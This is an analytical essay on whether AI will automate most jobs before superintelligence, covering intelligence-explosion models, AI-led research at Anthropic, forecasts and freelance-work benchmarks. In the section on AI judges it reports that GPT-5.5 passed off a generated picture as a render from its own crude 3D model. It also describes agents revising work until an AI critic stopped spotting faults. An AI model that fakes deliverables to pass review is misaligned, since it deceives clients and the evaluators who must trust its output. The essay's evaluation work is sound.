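Karnofsky, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, imagines AI taking over truck driving. More than three million Americans would lose their jobs, but he expects them to find others, as people have through centuries of automation. To keep them out of work permanently, AI would have to outperform them at essentially everything anyone would pay them to do. Karnofsky thinks plenty of work looks hard to automate, such as caring for people who want human company, doing intricate jobs by hand and interviewing neighbours. These jobs might pay well, because automation elsewhere would have made society richer.

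For low-skilled workers to be unable to find any job, AI and robots would therefore have to do everything that, say, a tenth of people can do. This might take human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skills. Karnofsky compares such systems with AI that could do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do. He sees a solid chance that the second kind would come first, because it might not need human hands or social skills. He suspects that people who expect AI to replace low-skilled workers decades before scientists are assuming it will find the same things easy and hard as humans do. Events have supported him on that point, since the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI before robots could do ordinary housework.

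However, Karnofsky's argument is about lasting unemployment, while the order claim is about AI doing most jobs. AI could take over most of today's desk jobs while the people who did them became carers and builders. That would be mass automation with little unemployment, and Karnofsky gives no reason to think it would be brief. He also sets temporary displacement aside, because he sees no reason to expect AI's effect to be importantly different from the ordinary loss and creation of jobs. But if AI took over another occupation every few months, people might retrain for jobs that disappeared before they finished. Unemployment could then stay high for years even if AI was still worse than people at many things.

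Much of science also involves physical work, such as experiments in biology and chemistry, so AI might need good robots to automate all of science. The argument works best for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. Their September paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think companies may well automate AI research and development (R&D) before most other work, because it is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and automating it would give a company a major advantage over its rivals. AI companies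 also know this work better than any other.

The explosion would come from a loop in which AI systems that are good at research add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems or finds ways to run more copies on the same chips. Either result enlarges the workforce again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while better chips take years of construction and manufacturing.

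The AI workforce could be very large. By their estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ fragments of text a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

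Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster. They would often duplicate each other's work, and discoveries get harder to find once a field has used up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, which they call the returns to research effort:

*r* = λ ÷ β

Here λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra research labour, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

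Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. It gives averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. At a constant pace, they would take about 40 months, and with the same β and an *r* of 0.8, more than six years.

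The data do not rule out an *r* of 0.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of those fields the 90% range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding computing power quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from having more chips. Correcting for this would lower *r*, but most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including those would raise it.

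The ninth doubling in this calculation also takes only about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Progress could be that fast only if developers kept improving a model they had already trained, or if training became much shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities, but it is unclear how far either could go.

A shortage of computing power for experiments may be the most serious obstacle. If testing ideas for larger models takes proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Those improvements might be enough if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but these may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. Training data could run short too. Models can generate their own practice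 material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology feedback often has to come from slow and costly experiments.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an intelligence explosion fits the existing evidence, and that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one. This seems fair, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that an explosion will happen. The 17 months would also begin only once AI did all AI research, which is more than the paper tentatively extrapolates for mid-2028, when it expects AI to be able to do research projects lasting several months.

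### From better AI research to better AI at everything else

A company could automate AI research and still have AI that is bad at most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything. He says OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't be his video editor. He still expects narrow skill at AI research to produce general ability, because learning methods developed for one task tend to work on others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images and much else. They first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple coding, and those methods also worked on other tasks.

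Patel also thinks today's AI is well suited to AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he accepts that AI shows little sign of asking deep new questions in mathematics and has mostly solved problems that people had already stated. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. An AI that tried thousands of ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore be very useful to the company even if it never produced a new theory.

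One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that improving a score is easy compared with choosing a score worth improving. A company that wants a model to edit video better, for example, has to define good editing in a way that a computer can grade and the model can't cheat. Patel suggests measures that do not depend on any one job, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he commissioned of improvements in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did, and the data had improved mainly because AI researchers had found better ways to filter it and to create synthetic text, which did not require experts in other fields.

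The study is useful evidence about that first stage, but it does not show that a model can learn an editor's or a lawyer's judgement without feedback from people who have it. Tests of AI as a researcher are also less favourable than the mathematics. For example, the results of the agents Owen and Bye tested fell far short of those from a training technique people had already found. For Patel's argument to hold, AI would have to get much better at finding such techniques, and the results would have to carry over to ordinary work.

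### How much AI research AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work logs, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. "Led" means that AI did most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

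The growth in coding began earlier. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share at over 90% in September.

These figures are good evidence that AI companies are automating their own work quickly. They are weaker evidence that AI progress is speeding up, partly because AI may write longer code than a person would, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. *When AI builds itself*, also by Anthropic, separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, and the share of code mostly measures engineering. The 26% covers both, but it comes from Claude's ratings of Claude and does not show how much faster the work went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as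 a whole would go only about a third faster.

Even a large speed-up in staff work may have only a modest effect on AI progress, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that its employees would need to be about 40 times as productive as normal, roughly ten times the boost it observed. Because these estimates are so far apart, nobody can yet work out how fast AI is improving from a figure for employee productivity.

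METR, the evaluator, tried to measure directly how fast models were improving. Its staff examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the test scores, and the estimate was 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Many of the tests had clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

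METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. This is the best public evidence for the feedback argument. But AI could double the pace by helping people work faster, and an intelligence explosion would require the gains to keep building on each other.

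### Forecasts of the gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson made an influential early estimate of how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority.

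Davidson guessed that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective computing, which is computing power multiplied by software quality. His main scenario took about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five once he included AI's help with research and the wider economy. When he varied the uncertain assumptions, the median fell to about three years. He personally gave a 10% chance that it would take less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

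Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI that could do all cognitive tasks. He argued that human-level AI would multiply research effort on software by more than ten, and that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, now use a doubling time of four and a half months. But his three-year estimate covers what AI could do and leaves out delays in putting it to use, so it is not a forecast of how quickly people would lose their jobs.

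*My AI Opinions*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates those delays separately. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that AI will be able to do 90% of desk jobs by 2034. From that point, his median estimate is four years until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, although different systems may excel in different fields. From the same point, his median is ten years until AI actually does half of desk jobs. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, but AI is spreading faster and could do much of the work of installing itself.

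| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey | AI able to do every task | AI able to do every occupation | 69 years |
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do all of them | 3 years |
| Davidson | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of desk jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years |
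| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of desk jobs | AI doing half of desk jobs | 10 years |

The 69-year gap in Grace and colleagues' survey is probably better evidence of how people answer surveys than of the order in which events will happen. Taken literally, it would leave plenty of time for superintelligence to arrive before AI could do every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives a more recent forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, but no date for what follows.

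On Alexander's numbers, superintelligence could come before mass automation even without an intelligence explosion. If employers take ten years to adopt human-level AI, researchers have ten years to improve on it. Slow adoption therefore makes a long period of mass automation before superintelligence less likely, unless research is slow as well. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic describing a similar situation, in which the pace for most people would depend on real-world bottlenecks "even if the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute."

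The timing also depends on how superintelligence is defined. Alexander has a stricter category for AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. His median estimate is that this arrives ten years after AI can do 90% of desk jobs, which is also his median for when AI is actually doing half of those jobs. In the scenario he considers most likely, both happen around the late 2030s.

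Several forecasters shortened their estimates in autumn 2026. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) suggests, from a naive extrapolation of METR's findings, that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. This is a large inference from one estimated doubling, and much of the evidence for that doubling is secret.

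In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. He does not think there is enough evidence that AI could keep improving quickly with a fixed supply of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. His two figures don't establish whether superintelligence or full automation would come first, since an explosion in 2033 would be consistent with both and could still bring superintelligence before full automation.

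### The case for broad automation

In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating work throughout the economy, and much less from automating research. In their view, research and development accounts for only a modest part of economic growth. They also pointed out that a researcher's job takes many abilities besides abstract reasoning, so AI that could do the whole job could already do much other work.

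*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes a related comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which involved more horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people to cities. By analogy, a large supply of very intelligent AI would be only one of many changes behind faster economic growth.

This is a good argument against expecting a few automated laboratories to transform the economy by themselves. It is less persuasive about the order of events, because AI research might add little to economic output directly and still produce the systems that later automate everything else. The point about researchers' other abilities is also stronger for medicine, where someone has to run trials and handle samples, than for AI research. But if most of the profit comes from automating ordinary work, companies have a reason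 to use their chips to serve customers and to train models for many jobs, which could leave less computing power for the experiments that an intelligence explosion needs.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

The most useful evidence would be how the pace of AI progress changes as AI does more of the research. Suppose Claude came to lead nearly all of Anthropic's research, and software efficiency began doubling every two months instead of every four and a half, without much more computing power for experiments. That would be strong evidence that superintelligence would come first. If the pace barely changed even with AI leading nearly all the research, computing power or some other bottleneck would probably be limiting progress, and a long period of human-level AI would look more likely.

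It would also help to know whether progress in AI research carries over to other work. Patel's argument would be in doubt if each new model were better at training its successor but still poor at editing video. Rapid gains in jobs that developers had not specifically trained a model for would support the argument. Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research is worth repeating with newer models. If agents regularly produced research good enough for leading conferences, that would remove one of the main reasons to expect people to remain the bottleneck.

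The claim that AI could do most jobs before superintelligence arrives would gain support if employers handed whole occupations over to AI while AI research advanced at a steady pace. Slow adoption alone would not support it, because adoption could be just as slow if superintelligence came first. Robots also matter if "most jobs" includes manual work. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed.

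Outsiders may not be able to see the most important evidence. To estimate *r* properly, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, much of the necessary data exists only inside the companies, and what they now report is incomplete and uneven.

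## How much paid work AI can do from start to finish

Forecasts of when AI will take over most jobs differ by decades, partly because people disagree about how much work AI can already do. Tests built from real work can settle some of this disagreement. In one of the hardest, the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt whole freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably in October 2025, and the best model completed 41.3% in November 2026. Other tests of AI at work give quite different results, mainly because they use different kinds of tasks.

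### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, describes how the team hired 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The team added some projects from other sources, checked everything and kept 240 projects in 23 fields, including video, graphic design, 3D modelling, architecture, audio, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

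An AI agent receives the brief and the input files and must produce the finished work without asking questions. Three people then compare the result with the professional's work. They decide whether it meets the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Reviewers forgive minor flaws if the professional's work has similar ones, but they fail a project for any fault that makes it unusable.

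Reviewers agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judge well, because people will usually agree by chance when almost every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked every project the reviewers had passed. They also rechecked 50 random comparisons and found no wrongly rejected work, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 6%, more than twice the best score at the time. Reviewers also know which version a person made and are trained on common faults in AI work, so they may be stricter than a client who didn't know.

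The index covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need a team or regular contact with a client, such as project management and tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out most legal work for privacy reasons, and content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding content writing almost certainly lowers the score, while excluding teamwork and contact with clients may raise it.

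In the first round, Manus did best of the six agents, completing six of the 240 projects acceptably. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all 240, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, reviewers found 45.6% of submissions poor in quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% affected by corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and some drawings showed a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts.

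### The rise to 41.3%

In July 2026 the project's organisers published results for three newer models in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores for four later models, including 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

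| Results from | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

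The organisers first announced a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, the figure in Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the organisers had evaluated the model on only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to it. About 35 of those had passed. If the model had failed the remaining 22 projects, it would have scored 14.6%. Its final score matches 38 passes out of 240, so it apparently passed about three of the 22.

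The agents tested in July also had more resources than those tested in 2025. The first test capped model use at $30 a project, and the agents spent only $2.34 on average. By July the cap was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more for the same amount of text. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and could use a powerful graphics chip when a task needed one. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool that let them take screenshots, click and type. A second agent, the critic, opened the files and compared them with the brief. The first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

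The $150 cap is not far below the median human price of $200 per project. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, because about five in six attempts failed. The average human price was $633. Fable 5's actual cost per acceptable project was lower than $950, since most attempts finished under the cap. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same calculation gives about $360. A client would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded.

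Some of the July work looked good at first but failed on closer inspection. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. None of the three Fable 5 examples that the Center for AI Safety published would be acceptable as finished work.

### Problems with AI judges

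Another July project required a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render pictures from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from that model. Someone who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted it.

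To catch the fake, a reviewer has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes in it. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge that could open both versions in the right programs and compare them. The researchers set the judge's pass mark so that its pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human reviewers' 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge's scores were therefore more than twice as high as they should have been, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

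The researchers' explanation is that judging this work takes the same skill with professional software that AI agents lack when they do it. The new set-up may also have contributed. By July the agents were revising their work until an AI critic accepted it, so the remaining faults were often ones an AI would miss. An AI judge would then overrate the newest models the most, which is a serious problem for anyone using AI judges to measure progress.

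OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, its own test of AI at work. The grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. This result isn't directly comparable with the previous one, because a grader can agree with people on most comparisons and still inflate a score if most of its mistakes favour the AI.

### Extrapolating the trend

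If the automation rate keeps rising as it did between October 2025 and July 2026, we can estimate when it will pass 50%. A percentage cannot keep multiplying, because it stops at 100, so it makes more sense to follow the odds of success:

odds = share of projects that pass ÷ share that fail

The automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The odds, meaning the automated share divided by the rest, rose from 0.026 to 0.188. That is about a sevenfold increase in roughly eight and a half months, or a doubling about every three months. A 50% automation rate corresponds to odds of 1, about 5.3 times the July figure. At the same pace, the odds would reach that level in another seven months, in February 2027.

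The November results are a first check on the trend, which implied a best score of about 32% for that month. Fable 5.2 scored considerably higher, while the next best model scored 21.3%, well below the predicted best. A trend line from October 2025 to Fable 5.2's score would pass 50% in late December 2026.

All of these dates could easily shift. The first score comes from six acceptable projects. If reviewers had accepted nine, the original calculation would give April 2027 instead of February, and if they had accepted three, it would give December 2026. The set-up also changed, and the organisers did not report rerunning the 2025 agents with the new tools and budgets. If the new set-up alone would have doubled Manus's score to 5%, the models have improved more slowly than it appears, and the date would move to June 2027. Anthropic's table does not give the budget, tools or graders behind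 the 41.3%, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the latest jump came from the model.

Progress is also uneven across fields. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% and 89.3% on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, but 17.9% and 41.3% on the freelance projects. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects and says it can create 3D worlds and animations. The index contains a lot of 3D and video work, so improving those skills could raise the score sharply without making much difference to other work, such as bookkeeping. The projects that agents still fail may depend on other skills that improve more slowly. Even if the odds of success kept doubling every three months, going from 50% to 95% would take about another year.

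### Three other tests of AI at work

METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's research, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. In simplified form:

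odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*k*

Here *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If *k* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, 80% of tasks lasting just under seven hours, and 10% of tasks lasting 243 hours. For an employer who needs work to succeed four times in five, the relevant limit would therefore be just under seven hours rather than 27.

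GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professional in 70.9% of comparisons, and its later models passed 80% in 2026.

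*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) compares two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing at a small set of tasks to succeeding at them, giving workers little warning. In a rising tide, it gradually improves at a wide range of tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues at MIT took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs.

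METR's formula helps show the difference. Each doubling of the horizon *h* multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^*k*. If a model completes a task 20% of the time and *k* is 3, one doubling raises the rate to 67%, which is a crashing wave. If *k* is 0.2, the rate rises only to 22%, and success rates improve slowly together on tasks of all lengths.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, rather than suddenly on a few. On tasks that take people three to four hours, its success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If this trend continues, they expect AI to complete most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. These figures are for work of minimally sufficient quality, and they expect comparable success at a superior standard to take several more years.

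| Test | Tasks | Who judges | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 whole freelance projects | Three trained reviewers per project | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a client | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| METR's time horizons | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers | Mostly computer programs | A correct result, half the time | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
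| GDPval | Single tasks from 44 occupations | Experts who don't know which version is the AI's | At least as good as the professional's work | Over 80% (2026) |
| MIT study | Over 3,000 text-based tasks | People who do the job | Minimally sufficient quality | About 65% on three- to four-hour tasks (2025) |

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but completed at most 2.5% of the projects in the freelance test, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) also notes the contrast between the two tests. Both tests compare AI's work with a professional's, so a difference in the pass standard probably explains only a small part of the gap.

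A more likely reason is that GDPval tests single tasks, while the index tests whole freelance projects. A project may need a drawing, a matching 3D model and several consistent pictures, and one bad file can ruin it. If a project had ten independent parts and a model got each one right 70.9% of the time, it would get all ten right only 3% of the time. This is close to GPT-5.2's score on the index, although the number of parts is made up and mistakes in real projects are rarely independent.

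That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because longer projects presumably have more parts, yet they didn't fail more often. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken, each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or play-test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

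A time horizon therefore means very little for the freelance projects. If success does not depend on length, *k* is zero, and METR's formula gives a 50% chance of success on every task, whatever the horizon. The actual success rate in July was far below 50%. So a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks gives no reason to expect a model to complete half of all 27-hour freelance projects. Length might still affect success within a single field, and the combined results would hide this if projects in the fields where AI does well happen to be longer.

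The type of output seems to matter more than the length of the task. METR's tasks are mostly software, GDPval's are mostly documents and other office work, and the MIT study used only text. The freelance projects include a lot of visual and audio work. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed because they could not check this work and correct their mistakes, especially in architecture and game development.

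An agent can also check its own work more easily on METR's tasks than on many of the freelance ones. An agent that writes software can usually run it, see an error and try again. One of the freelance briefs asked for a 60-second animated advertisement that explained a tree-care company's process and built trust in the brand, and an agent can't run a program to find out whether its advertisement builds trust. Tests of AI as a researcher show the same difference between checkable and open-ended work.

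Tests of broadly similar work can rank models differently. In head-to-head ratings on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 came slightly ahead of Fable 5.2, by 1,800 points to 1,785, but it succeeded only about half as often as Fable 5.2 on the freelance projects. A firm choosing a model for its accountants would learn more from trying both on its own accounts than from either score.

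### What a test of "most jobs" would need to measure

An automation rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, because the successes could be concentrated in a few fields or spread evenly across all of them. A test of whether AI can do most jobs would therefore have to report results by occupation and include enough work from each to show what share of the job AI can do.

A test of whether AI can do most jobs would also have to choose occupations by how many people work in them. Freelance platforms have many designers and animators but few receptionists. Even GDPval, whose sectors were chosen by their contribution to the economy, covers only 44 occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their 206 tasks come from areas where they expect the best models to matter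 most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately omit government and real estate. This sample is sensible for comparing expensive models, but wrong for judging whether AI can do most people's jobs.

The test would need to cover the parts of a job that nobody specifies in advance. In the Remote Labor Index, a person has already decided what the work is, gathered the files and described the desired result. An employee often has to work out what a client wants, notice that a colleague's figures are wrong, or decide which of six requests can wait. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. But he adds that in most jobs, using a computer is "just one task among many." A test that included manual and in-person jobs would also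 have to give the AI a robot.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which published the study. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small research organisation, and its work may be harder than most. Its standard is still useful, because an employer replacing a member of staff would want more than work that a client might accept once.

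The automation rate also counts a bad logo and a bad building plan equally, and it leaves out the time people spend finding failures. Reviewers in the first round took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have. If a manager needs two hours to check a project that would have taken a person three, AI that succeeds half the time may save nothing. Checking only some of the work is hard because agents' reliability is uneven.

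The best evidence would come from a trial in which AI agents took over randomly chosen jobs for several months while other people kept doing the same jobs. Employers could compare the results, costs and complaints, including problems that appeared only weeks later. Such a trial would be expensive, and its results would soon be out of date. At the pace METR currently measures, the time horizon of the best models would nearly double during a three-month trial.

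## Why automating most tasks may not automate most jobs

Suppose every case at a law firm takes nine hours of drafting and one hour of advice, and AI learns to do the drafting for free. A lawyer can now handle ten cases in the time one used to take. Even faster drafting would not raise that number, because each case still needs an hour of a lawyer's advice. The advice is a bottleneck, a part of the work that AI cannot do and which limits the gain from automating the rest.

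The same arithmetic applies to any job that needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does a share *s* of the work at no cost:

highest output per worker = previous output ÷ (1 − *s*)

When *s* is a third, which is Narayanan's rough estimate for writing code, a worker can produce at most 1.5 times as much as before. The limit rises to twice as much when *s* is half, and to ten times when it is nine tenths. The actual gain would be smaller if people had to pay for the AI or check its work. It could be larger if the proportions were not fixed, for instance if clients were happy with more drafting and less advice.

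### Where the freed workers go

Suppose AI lets ten lawyers at a firm do the work of a hundred. If clients bring the same number of cases, the other ninety need to find other work. If lower fees attract three times as many cases, thirty lawyers keep their jobs, and if they attract ten times as many, all hundred do. Economists call the response of sales to price the elasticity of demand. Cheaper production tends to create jobs in an occupation when a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 1%, and to remove jobs when it raises sales by less.

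In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that once AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans replies that lawyers in this position might have less legal work to do, so firms would need fewer of them.

Lawyers who leave can take up work that AI cannot do, and clients who pay lower fees have more money to spend on that work. If AI did 90% of the work in every occupation, the whole workforce could in principle move to the remaining tenth and produce ten times as much. At 99%, everyone could still have a job, and they could produce a hundred times as much. At 100%, output would no longer depend on the number of workers, and would be limited by machines, energy and materials instead. Automating the last 1% of work could therefore matter more to workers than automating the 49% before it.

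### When one bad step spoils the rest

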